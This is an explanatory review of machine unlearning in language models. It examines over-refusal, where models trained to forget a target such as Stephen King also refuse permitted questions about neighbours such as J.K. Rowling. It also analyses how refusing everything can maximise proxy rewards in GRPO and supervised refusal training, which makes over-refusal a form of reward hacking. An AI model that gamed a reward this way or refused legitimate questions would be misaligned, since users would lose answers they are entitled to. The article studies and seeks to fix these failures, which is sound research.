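# Over-refusal as reward hacking in language-model unlearning, and the boundary queries used against it

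## How refusing everything can win the reward in unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of the demand comes from privacy and copyright law. A person may invoke the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation to have their data removed, and authors have sued over books in the training text. Retraining the model on everything except the disputed material would be the clean solution, but Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) say in *MUSE* that this is too costly to be practical, especially when requests keep arriving. Most research therefore looks for cheaper ways to adjust the finished model.

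Suppose an operator wants a model to stop giving out what it knows about the novelist Stephen King, the target, but to keep answering questions about J.K. Rowling. This pair comes from *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose method trains on questions about both. The model should decline "Who wrote *The Shining*?", which is a forget query, but still answer "Who wrote *Harry Potter*?", which has the same form. A model that declines both has over-refused. Over-refusal is bad for users, but some training methods give it full reward.

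### The objective, and the retain set nobody has

Most methods start from two collections of examples. The forget set holds questions or passages about the target. The retain set holds material on which the model should behave as it did before. Training looks for the model parameters θ that make a sum of two losses as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

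The forget loss is low when the model has stopped producing facts about King, and the retain loss is low when it still answers correctly about Rowling. λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. If λ is zero, a model that has forgotten both King and Rowling scores as well as one that has forgotten only King.

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the usual methods, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the correct words about King become less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes those words less likely, but it measures their probability relative to the original model's and pushes less as that probability falls. Either method can add a retain loss. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), gradient ascent did better with a retain loss than without one.

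The retain set is everything in the training data that is not about the target, but in practice nobody can list it. A model may have learned that King wrote *The Shining* from film reviews, library catalogues and interviews with other novelists, and *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares tracing every such source to looking for a needle in a haystack. The training corpora of most open models are also not public. Zhang and colleagues state the problem formally. The full set of texts behind the model's knowledge of King is unobservable, so anyone doing the unlearning has only part of it. The true retain set is the training data minus that full set, so it is unobservable too.

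In real use, there is also too much non-target data for anyone to go through. For this reason, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps 400 non-target examples out of unlearning and uses them only for testing, although its benchmark has the full list. Elsewhere, a practitioner has a small sample at best and has to decide what goes into it. Maini and colleagues suggest that text close in meaning to the forget set would be a good candidate, which favors questions about Rowling over questions about photosynthesis.

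### Three benchmarks and one score

Jin and colleagues built RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) around 200 famous people. They provide only the target's name and the original model, without a forget or retain corpus. To test forgetting, they used GPT-4 to help write 13,131 probes: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the knowledge, for instance through role play or by asking in French. They kept only probes that Llama 3 8B could answer before any unlearning.

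Another 11,379 probes cover the target's neighbours, which are topics closely related to the person but not entirely about them. The team chose these topics by following links on the target's Wikipedia page. A model that has unlearned King should no longer say who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still say who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The film question is arguably harder than a neighbour question about Rowling, because it includes the title of King's own novel.

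In MUSE-Books, one half of the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the forget set is the text of J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is a collection of articles from the Harry Potter FanWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia. One retain question is which spell opens things, so a model that refuses every question about Harry Potter will do badly on retention. The benchmark measures forgetting by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the book, and by asking it questions about the book's content.

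TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, uses invented authors instead of real people. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 create 200 of them, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and trained models on the full set. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent). Since the authors do not exist, the experimenters know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from. They can also train a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors and compare the unlearned model against it, which is not an option in real unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

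TOFU shows why neighbours get so much attention. When a Llama-2-7B model was trained to unlearn ten invented authors with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, its scores fell most on the other invented authors, who were closest to the target, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts about the world. That training involved no refusals, so this is evidence about forgetting in general and only indirectly about over-refusal.

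All three benchmarks score answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. The recall version, which RWKU and TOFU use, divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. For the question about Jack Torrance, where the reference is "Jack Nicholson", an answer that contains the full name scores 1. "I do not know the answer" and "Robert De Niro" both score 0. The wrong answer "Jack Lemmon" scores 0.5, more than the refusal.

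On questions about the target a low overlap is good, and the work on RULE calls this number forget quality. On neighbour questions a high overlap is good, and the name is retain quality. (In TOFU "forget quality" means something else, the result of a statistical test against the reference model, where higher is better.)

The Torrance example shows that a low score on a neighbour question can come from either a refusal or a wrong answer. Maini and colleagues warn that two answers with the same low ROUGE score may be very different. When Jin and colleagues read individual outputs on forget queries, they found that models that had learned to reject questions usually refused, while models after gradient ascent or NPO tended to give a false answer. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) likewise concludes that RWKU scores are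 not enough to identify the behaviour behind them. A fall in retain quality is therefore consistent with over-refusal but does not prove it, so somebody has to read or classify the answers.

### A reward with two winners

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed example answers with a scoring rule. The model writes its own answers, the rule gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rule only approximates what the designers want, so an answer can score well without being what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward.

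In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Formally, a proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in strictly opposite order.

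Unlearning has its own attic. Suppose a model earns 1 whenever it refuses a forget query and 0 when it answers one, and suppose training includes no other questions. Three policies are worth comparing:

| Policy | Question about King | Question about Rowling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | answers | answers | 0 |
| Refuse everything | refuses | refuses | 1 |
| Refuse only the target | refuses | answers | 1 |

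The last two policies earn the same reward because the reward calculation doesn't use the column in which they differ. More training or a better optimizer doesn't help. Which policy the model ends up with depends on where it started and which is easier to learn, and "refuse" may well be easier than "refuse if this is about King".

The table shows only a tie, and the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues requires a reversal. Real models, however, never behave this uniformly. If one model refuses 95 percent of King questions and answers every Rowling question, while another refuses everything, the first earns a reward of 0.95 and the second earns 1. The first is the better model as long as the King questions matter less than twenty times as much as the Rowling questions, yet the reward ranks it lower, which is a strict reversal.

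*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts optimization as reward hacking when the resulting policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. By that test, a model that refuses everything counts only if its operator would have been better off leaving the original alone. This seems likely for a general assistant that now refuses every question about a writer, but perhaps not for a model that had been reciting patients' records. For most purposes here, a looser definition is enough, in which the model raises its measured reward in a way that fails to serve the purpose the reward stands for.

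Zhang and colleagues describe the failure as "over-rejection" and collapse into "universal refusal", without calling it reward hacking. Balbastre and colleagues do use the term, writing of "reward-hacking endpoints", and they ask for more than correct refusal. When a question about the target allows a general answer that leaks nothing, they want the model to give that answer, and they count a model that refuses every such question as not having learned this behaviour.

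The vocabulary matters more because over-refusal has at least two causes. In the first, the reward never penalises it, as in the table. The model has learned the behaviour it was rewarded for, and the remedy is to change the reward, for instance by adding questions that earn something only when the model answers them. In the second, the reward is sound and the model would lose points by refusing everything, but it generalizes badly from its training. Training covers a limited number of questions, and a model that handles all of them correctly may still refuse a question about a third novelist whom the training data never mentioned. The model gains no reward by this refusal, so "hacking" is the wrong word, and the remedy is more or better-chosen examples.

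Real cases can mix the two. Zhang and colleagues report that a model they had first trained on examples of refusing questions about the target often also refused similar questions that it should have answered. The examples were all correct, since the model should refuse questions about King. None of them involved refusing a question about Rowling, but they also didn't show which similar questions the model should still answer.

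### What a group of eight answers can teach

Even a reward that does penalise over-refusal may have no effect, for a reason that lies in the training algorithm. Much of the work on reinforcement learning for unlearning uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of answers, called rollouts, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group. With *k* rollouts and rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, the advantage of rollout *i* is

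$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes that answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the reward for a question about Rowling is 1 for a proper answer and 0 for a refusal, and the model refuses in all eight rollouts of a group. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and no reward differs from it. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the advantage comes out as 0. The reward therefore leaves the model unchanged, even though all eight rollouts are wrong.

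Suppose one of the eight responses is a proper answer and the other seven are refusals. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each refusal gets about −0.38. This strongly reinforces the answer, but the model may rarely produce one. If it answers such questions 5 percent of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains an answer is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent, so about two groups in three give no push toward answering. If it answers 1 percent of the time, the chance drops to about 8 percent.

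Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replay What Matters* that questions on which all rollouts score high also contribute almost nothing to later training. Those questions are only inefficient. A group of eight wrongful refusals is worse, because the model gets no correction where it most needs it.

A larger group is more likely to include an answer. At a 5 percent answer rate, 32 rollouts would contain at least one about 81 percent of the time. But larger groups did not restore the missing signal when Balbastre and colleagues tried them on the opposite problem, models that kept giving out facts about the target. In pilot runs with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, they raised the group size from 8 to 16 and then 32 rollouts. The wanted behaviour was presumably much rarer than one rollout in twenty.

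An unmodified model has this problem with refusals. It answers questions about King almost every time, so there are almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, a short round of supervised training on refusals, before any reinforcement learning. This makes refusals frequent enough for the reward to work on King questions. But it also makes the model refuse more questions about Rowling, and each added refusal lowers the chance that a group will contain an answer to reinforce.

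## Supervised training to say "I don't know", and how it spread

The warm start was once a complete unlearning method. In 2024, a year before RULE, several groups collected questions about the target, paired each one with a refusal, and fine-tuned the model until it reproduced the refusals. This method is attractive because the operator chooses what users will see, whereas a model after gradient ascent may invent facts about King or produce gibberish. But the fine-tuned models also refused questions about other subjects.

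### Fine-tuning under the name of preference optimization

Maini and colleagues took TOFU's questions about the authors to forget and replaced the true answers with one of 100 ways of saying "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs and on questions about the other authors, with the loss

$$L_{\text{idk}}(\theta) = L(D_R;\theta) + L(D_F^{\text{idk}};\theta)$$

Here *L* is the average negative log-probability of the words in the answer. *D*<sub>R</sub> contains retained questions paired with their true answers, and *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>idk</sup> contains forget queries paired with refusals. The refusals are phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "That's a mystery to me as well", and none includes an author's name.

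The paper calls this method Preference Optimization, which is a little misleading because the method is plain fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, using the original model as a baseline. Maini and colleagues first tried DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, but found it unstable.

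Each pass through the forget set uses at most one retained question per forget query, so that the amount of training grows with the size of the unlearning request. Forgetting ten authors, for example, takes 200 forget queries and at most 200 of the 3,800 retained questions per pass.

The model's general usefulness first fell steeply while forgetting improved, then rose slowly as forgetting got worse. Maini and colleagues attribute this pattern to a conflict between the two losses. Their usefulness score combines several measures over retained authors, real authors and world facts, so it can't be used to tell how much of the fall came from refusals.

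### Excessive ignorance

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call a model excessively ignorant when it refuses most questions in the retain set. They repeated the training on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and scored its answers in six ways. The scores include the word overlap from the previous section, the average probability the model gives to each word of the true answer, and the entailment score, which is the share of answers that a separate language model classifies as following from the true one.

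Model utility is the harmonic mean of all six scores over retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a single score near zero brings it near zero too. Forget efficacy is high when answers about the forgotten authors have little in common with the correct answers. The table compares TOFU's ordinary retain loss with the answer-preservation (AP) loss that Yuan and colleagues propose.

| Authors to forget | Retain loss | Overlap, retained authors | Probability of true answer, retained authors | Model utility | Forget efficacy |
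|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | AP | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 | ordinary | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | AP | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | ordinary | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 20 | AP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When trained with the ordinary loss to forget ten authors, the model kept almost none of its answers about the other 190. It also failed on questions about world facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Overlap on these questions was 0.00, compared with 0.41 for gradient ascent with the same retain loss.

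Yuan and colleagues did not publish a count of refusals, but their sample outputs suggest that refusals rather than wrong answers caused the low overlap. When asked which romance author comes from Kingston, Jamaica, the model trained with the ordinary loss replied "That's a mystery to me as well", which matches one of the training refusals word for word. The model trained with the AP loss named the right author.

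The probabilities also suggest that the model kept most of its knowledge about the retained authors but refused to share it. At ten authors, it gave the true words an average probability of 0.74 yet produced almost none of them. The probability score is calculated by giving the model the question and the correct words so far, then measuring how likely it finds the next correct word. A model that would start its own answer with "I'm not sure" can therefore still score well, because the correct opening is supplied. Unfortunately, the model also kept most of its knowledge about the authors it was supposed to forget, whose true answers still had an average probability of 0.60.

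This suggests why the ordinary retain loss protects so little. Yuan and colleagues argue that it only keeps the probability of the true answers high, which refusal training barely lowers anyway, and that nothing directly lowers the probability of refusals. A second reason is probably that the ordinary loss averages over all the words of an answer, while perhaps only the first one or two words of a twenty-word answer decide whether the model answers or refuses. The loss on the remaining words can stay low even if the model always refuses.

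The AP loss compares the two responses directly:

$$L_{\text{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula *x* is a retained question, *y* is its true answer, and *y′* is a refusal drawn at random. σ is the logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>), and β is a constant, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes less likely relative to the true answer. Each training step lowers log *p*(*y′*|*x*) and raises log *p*(*y*|*x*), with the weight

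$$W = \frac{1}{1 + \left(p(y\mid x;\theta)/p(y'\mid x;\theta)\right)^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the true answer is ten billion times as likely as the refusal, which is plausible for whole sentences. The ratio raised to the power 0.1 is 10, so the weight is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the refusal becomes as likely as the answer, the weight rises to 0.5. The loss therefore gives the most weight to retained questions that the model is starting to refuse.

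In the table, the AP loss restores most of the answers and lowers forget efficacy by at most 0.05. Recovery is less complete with 20 authors to forget, where the entailment score on retained authors was 0.63, compared with 0.92 with two.

Yuan and colleagues also tested unlearning of real people, using Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to forget 20 people and retain 20 others, then tested it on 20 more whom the training had never mentioned. Overlap on this last group was 0.78 before unlearning, 0.002 after training with the ordinary loss and 0.71 with the AP loss. This is better evidence than the TOFU result, because the protection carried over to new people. The ordinary loss also cut accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, from 51 to 25 percent (34 with AP). School mathematics fell by only one point, so the refusals seem to have depended on the form of the question.

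Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, did not solve the problem. With ten TOFU authors to forget, LoRA training with the ordinary loss kept utility at 0.75, but forget efficacy dropped to 0.26. The model still answered questions about everyone, including the people it should have refused to discuss.

The AP loss depends on the retain set too. In another experiment, the team unlearned TOFU's authors 10 percent at a time, shrinking the retain set each time. By the end, the model still answered questions about the few remaining authors but did badly on real authors and world facts. Adding unrelated instruction examples to keep the retain set at 2,000 largely prevented this.

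Later researchers used the AP loss as a standard comparison. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) lists it among the extensions of plain refusal training, and *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

### Putting the name into the refusal

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, approached the same problem through the training examples. They suspected that an answer like "I don't know" cannot teach a model whose information to protect. Their dataset, RETURN, covers 2,492 real people. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about each person from the opening summary of their Wikipedia page. They kept the 466 people for whom Llama 3 8B answered at least 80 percent of the questions correctly, and assigned a tenth of them to the forget set and the rest to the retain set. They made half of each person's questions available for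 training and used the other half for testing.

Their method adds the person's name to the refusals, using 100 templates such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name. It also moves questions from one person to another. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" becomes "What is Darrell Hammond's nationality?", and since Hammond is a person to forget, the new answer is a refusal. For a person to keep, such as the musician Brian Eno, the new answer is whatever the original model said to the altered question. The same kind of question can now appear with a refusal or an answer, depending on the name. The altered questions are close to boundary queries, but the method picks them at random and not for their closeness to a forget query.

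The forget score is the percentage of its original accuracy that the model lost on the people it was meant to forget. The retain score is the percentage it kept on everyone else.

| Refusals | Retain loss | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | none | 96.5 | 3.2 |
| With name and moved questions | none | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| "I don't know" | match original model | 96.2 | 52.0 |
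| With name only | match original model | 94.4 | 63.8 |
| With name and moved questions | match original model | 93.7 | 67.8 |
| "I don't know" | true answers | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| With name only | true answers | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| With name and moved questions | true answers | 81.1 | 76.3 |

By far the biggest gain comes from including retain data. Without it, the refusals with names spread even more completely than "I don't know". With it, the names add 12 points to the retain score in one case and 15 in the other, though in the second case the forget score drops by 19. The moved questions then add at most 4 points to the retain score, but they raise the forget score by 10 in that second case. Even with the best retain score, the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy on people it was not supposed to forget.

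These scores come from an automatic judge that marks an answer wrong only if it contradicts the reference, and a refusal doesn't obviously contradict anything. The forget scores near 100 suggest that the judge usually marked refusals wrong anyway. But any refusal it didn't mark wrong counted as correct, so the true retain scores may be somewhat lower.

A privacy request usually concerns one or a few people. When Liu and colleagues reduced the forget set to 1 percent of the 466 people, or about five, the retain score was 22.9 for "I don't know" and 28.5 for their method. They attribute these scores to their training budget, which, like TOFU's, allows only as many retain examples as forget examples. An operator could use more retain examples.

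DPO results were inconsistent between studies. With refusals as the preferred answers and true answers as the retain data, DPO reached a forget score of only 32 in this study, so the model mostly kept answering. In the TOFU runs by Yuan and colleagues, the same combination reduced utility to zero once there were ten authors to forget.

### Why the refusals spread

A forget set might contain 200 questions about ten authors, including twenty about King. Before training, the model is very unlikely to answer any of them with "I don't know". Each example changes the weights to make a refusal more likely. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is about King, but it is also about a novelist, and it is a short factual question in a message from a user. In the forget set, questions with any of these features are followed by a refusal, so the examples don't show that the model should refuse only because a question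 is about King.

The broader features also apply to more of the training examples. Twenty examples teach the model to refuse questions about King, while all 200 teach it to refuse short questions about writers. A weight change that makes refusal more likely for every such question lowers the loss on the whole forget set at once, so the model may well learn to refuse them all before it learns ten separate rules for ten authors.

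The answers don't correct this. In ordinary fine-tuning, one question needs a title and the next a date, so the model has to use the details of each question to lower its loss. Here it can lower its loss without those details, because "I'm not sure" fits all 200 questions. A refusal that includes the name from the question does require the model to pick out that name, but copying whatever name appears is just as general a rule, and a model that says it can't discuss Rowling is following it correctly. That would explain the retain score of 0.1.

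Only training examples with answers other than refusals can teach the model that a question being about a novelist is not enough reason to refuse. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that read images, where a refusal component trained without explicit non-refusal cases overreacts to inputs that partly resemble forgotten concepts. Its remedy is to weaken the component, when the model is in use, for inputs with little relevance to those concepts. Maini and colleagues make the more general point that machine learning is built to generalize, while unlearning one author requires something like overfitting.

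Missing examples cannot fully explain why refusals spread, however, because they still spread in the TOFU runs, which included up to one retained question for every forget query. Training has to include contrasting examples and also penalize refusals on them strongly enough. The AP loss changes only the penalty, and it recovered most of the answers.

Supervised refusal does not always spread this far. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains models toward the reply "No idea" and tests them on 400 retained questions close to the forgotten topics, each in its original form and nine paraphrases. Refusals and garbled repetitions of refusal words made up 4.2 percent of the answers. The rate was 0.5 percent for space missions and 9.0 percent for questions near the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. All 400 questions came from the training data, so this test is easier than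 one using nearby questions the models had not trained on.

### Whether this is reward hacking

In the usual sense it is not, because supervised training has no reward.

The term "reward hacking" arguably still applies. The definition by Skalse and colleagues compares policies regardless of the training algorithm, so a low loss can stand in for a high reward. Without retain data, the loss does not distinguish between refusing everything and refusing only the target, just like the King-only reward in the previous section. The ordinary retain loss is also an imperfect proxy if a model can refuse nearly every retained question and still give the true answers a high probability.

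But when training includes retain data, it slightly penalizes the model for refusing a question about Rowling, so those refusals look more like poor generalization than reward hacking.

Supervised training also never scores the model's own answer to a question about Rowling. The AP loss comes closest, because it compares a prewritten refusal with the true answer. Zhang and colleagues followed the refusal training with reinforcement learning, which does score the model's own answers, so the model can lose the whole reward for a question it wrongly refuses.

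## Rewards without boundary queries: PURGE and a comparison of four rewards

Reinforcement learning can penalize a model for refusing a question about Rowling only if training includes questions about Rowling. PURGE, short for Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure, trains on questions about the target alone. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) introduced it in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The method samples groups of answers with GRPO and checks each one against a list of forbidden words and phrases. If *m*(*y*) is the number of matches in an answer *y*, the reward is

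$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(y) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m(y) > 0 \end{cases}$$

### The word list, and why a refusal passes

Zaradoukas and colleagues started the list for King with questions about him that the makers of RWKU had released for refusal training. They had the model answer these questions, gave the answers to GPT-4, and asked it for names, titles, places and other items specific to King. They told GPT-4 to leave out generic words such as "book" and "author". They then checked the results by hand and kept the 50 most descriptive items for each target.

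Under this reward, answering "Who wrote *The Shining*?" with "Stephen King" earns 0, while "I don't know" and "Ernest Hemingway" both earn 1. A refusal that mentions King by name, like the named refusals in the previous section, would also earn 0.

Since a refusal and a false answer earn the same reward, GRPO reinforces whichever the model already tends to produce. For PURGE that seems to have been false answers. Its reward allows a model to refuse everything, but none of the twelve sample outputs printed in the paper, which are about three celebrities, is a refusal. The model named Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* as King's first book and dated one of King's awards to 2012 instead of 2003. It also changed the title of the singer Marie Osmond's first single from "Paper Roses" to "Paper Rosie", a misspelling that an exact word match would miss.

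For everything unrelated to the target, PURGE relies on a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original's. Zaradoukas and colleagues prove that if *u* scores the usefulness of an answer between 0 and 1, its average over retained questions changes by at most

$$\Delta_u \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

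The measured divergence was about 0.05, which limits the change to about 0.16. Training computes the divergence on questions about the target, but the bound is supposed to hold for other questions. A model could stay this close to the original on questions about King and still move much further from it on questions about Rowling, so the bound doesn't rule out over-refusal.

The main experiment used Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 20 people from RWKU. The table gives the average word overlap with the true answers.

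| Method | Target, fill-in-the-blank | Target, questions | Target, adversarial | Neighbours, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbours, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.538 |
| Supervised refusal | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.544 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.513 | 0.525 |

PURGE barely affected the neighbours, but it also forgot much less than NPO. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute NPO's stronger forgetting to its forget data, which has about 22 times as many tokens per person. Supervised refusal hardly changed anything here, perhaps because the learning rate was very low. Its good neighbour scores therefore don't contradict the spread of refusals described in the previous section.

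PURGE forgot even less on TOFU. On the benchmark's forget-quality test, where 1 is ideal, it scored about 10<sup>−19</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−22</sup> before unlearning and 10<sup>−10</sup> for NPO. A method that changes the model so little is unlikely to cause over-refusal, so it is hard to credit the reward for keeping neighbouring knowledge intact.

### Graded penalties

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish an answer with one forbidden word from an answer with ten. If all eight answers in a group contain at least one forbidden word, the model learns nothing from that group. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried two rewards that fall gradually.

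Their exponential reward is

$$R_{\exp}(y) = e^{-m(y)/\tau}$$

where τ controls how quickly the reward falls. At their preferred setting of 0.5, an answer with no match earns 1, an answer with one match earns about 0.14, and an answer with two earns about 0.02. The gap between one match and two looks small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so it can still produce large advantages when every answer in the group leaks.

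The other reward gives each forbidden item a weight and subtracts the weights of the items that appear from 1, stopping at 0. To set the weights, the team linked items with similar meanings into a network and ran PageRank, the web-search algorithm, starting from the target's name. An answer that mentions two central items weighted 0.9 each earns 0, while an answer with two marginal items weighted 0.1 each earns 0.8. A few items received most of the weight, so the best version of this reward spreads it more evenly.

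The PageRank reward sped up training. After 500 steps it had reduced overlap on questions about the target by 37 percent. With the 0/1 reward, this took 1,500 steps. By step 1,500, the difference in forgetting was small. On the fill-in-the-blank probes, overlap had fallen from 0.657 to 0.346 with PageRank, 0.372 with the 0/1 reward and 0.379 with the exponential one.

All three rewards still give the full 1 to any answer without a forbidden word, so a model that refuses everything gets the maximum. Grading only changes how fast training reaches an answer that passes.

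Performance on neighbouring knowledge also fell by about the same amount under each reward, with overlap on the fill-in-the-blank probes dropping from 0.604 to between 0.458 and 0.474. Zaradoukas and colleagues conclude that their rewards speed up forgetting without degrading neighbouring knowledge, but this is true only in comparison with the 0/1 reward. There was a clear loss compared with the original model. They attribute this loss to the training objective that the rewards share, which is plausible, but they didn't check whether the model was refusing the neighbour questions or getting them wrong.

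These results are also hard to reconcile with the first PURGE paper, where the same reward on the same model slightly raised the neighbour score. Even the untrained model scored differently in the two papers (0.498 and 0.604), so it is safer to compare scores only within each paper.

### A broader answer instead of a refusal

Balbastre and colleagues sorted models' answers by type for four rewards, which neither PURGE paper does. They judged the answers by their own standard, under which a broader answer that leaks nothing is better than a refusal. For example, a model that has unlearned Karl Marx might describe the Industrial Revolution when asked how it influenced him.

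RULE aims for refusals to such questions, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength that the model also refuses related questions it wasn't trained on. A model that refuses every question about King and answers every question about Rowling succeeds by their standard, but by the standard of Balbastre and colleagues it fails on every King question that allowed a broader answer. In RULE, "over-refusal" means refusing questions about other subjects, whereas all the refusals in this study are replies to questions about the target.

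The broader answer isn't obviously better for users. Balbastre and colleagues produced examples for their warm start by asking for text on a neighbouring topic that is "useful on its own but does not help answer the original question". Someone who asks which martial art Bruce Lee created and gets a short overview of martial arts may not realize that the model is withholding the answer, whereas a refusal makes this clear. The broader answer makes more sense for questions like the one about Marx, where the user may also want the background.

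The experiments used Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The ten targets came from RWKU and included Jennifer Lopez, Serena Williams, Marx and Confucius. For each target, the team trained every model size with all four rewards, with and without a warm start, for a total of 320 runs. Each combination ran with only one random seed, so the results show variation between targets but not between repeated runs. All the reinforcement learning used forget queries.

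The word-matching reward is PURGE's, with word lists from the PURGE release. The anti-refusal reward adds a classifier from garak, an open-source toolkit for testing the security of language models. It estimates the probability that an answer is a refusal. If *F* is the word-matching reward and *N* is the probability that the answer is not a refusal, then

$$R = 0.4F + 0.6NF$$

An answer with a forbidden word earns 0 because *F* is then 0. A clear refusal earns about 0.4, and a clean answer that the classifier accepts earns about 1. Because a refusal earns more than a leak, GRPO would reinforce the refusal in a group with seven leaks and one refusal.

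For the rubric reward, the same classifier first gives 0 to any response it recognizes as a refusal. The language model GPT-5.4-nano then answers five yes-or-no questions about each remaining response. The first matching row in this table sets the reward.

| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Leaks information specific to the target | 0.0 |
| Centres on the target | 0.1 |
| Avoids the question with boilerplate, filler or the like, but is useful | 0.2 |
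| Avoids it in this way and is not useful | 0.0 |
| Gives no useful information | 0.4 |
| Is useful but not about the broader topic | 0.6 |
| Is useful, about the broader topic and free of leaks | 1.0 |

The refusal reward is the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal. Balbastre and colleagues included it for contrast, to see what a model does when it is rewarded for refusing.

### What the models did on new questions

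The team set aside a fifth of the questions about each target and used 60 of them to test the trained models. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6-luna, labelled the answers. Leakage means an answer reveals information specific to the target. Broad helpfulness means it gives concrete, useful information about the wider topic. Avoidance covers refusals, claims not to know, changes of subject and generic talk about AI policy. An answer can have several labels.

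Before any training, the models leaked on nearly every question and almost never refused. For each label, the table shows the median share of answers across the ten targets after a warm start and reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Parameters | Leakage | Broad helpfulness | Refusal or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.5B | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.983 |
| Word matching | 1.5B | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.992 |
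| Word matching | 3B | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| Anti-refusal | 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.908 | 0.200 |
| Anti-refusal | 1.5B | 0.308 | 0.975 | 0.375 |
| Anti-refusal | 3B | 0.450 | 0.950 | 0.325 |
| Rubric | 0.5B | 0.008 | 0.983 | 0.708 |
| Rubric | 1.5B | 0.033 | 0.992 | 0.608 |
| Rubric | 3B | 0.017 | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Refusal | 0.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 1.5B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 3B | 0.000 | 0.067 | 1.000 |

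With the word-matching reward, the two smallest models ended up almost the same as with the refusal reward, although the word-matching reward does not check for refusals. The warm start had taught them to give broader answers, which would have earned just as much reward. Balbastre and colleagues hypothesize that refusing may be easier for GRPO to reinforce because chat models already learned to refuse in earlier training.

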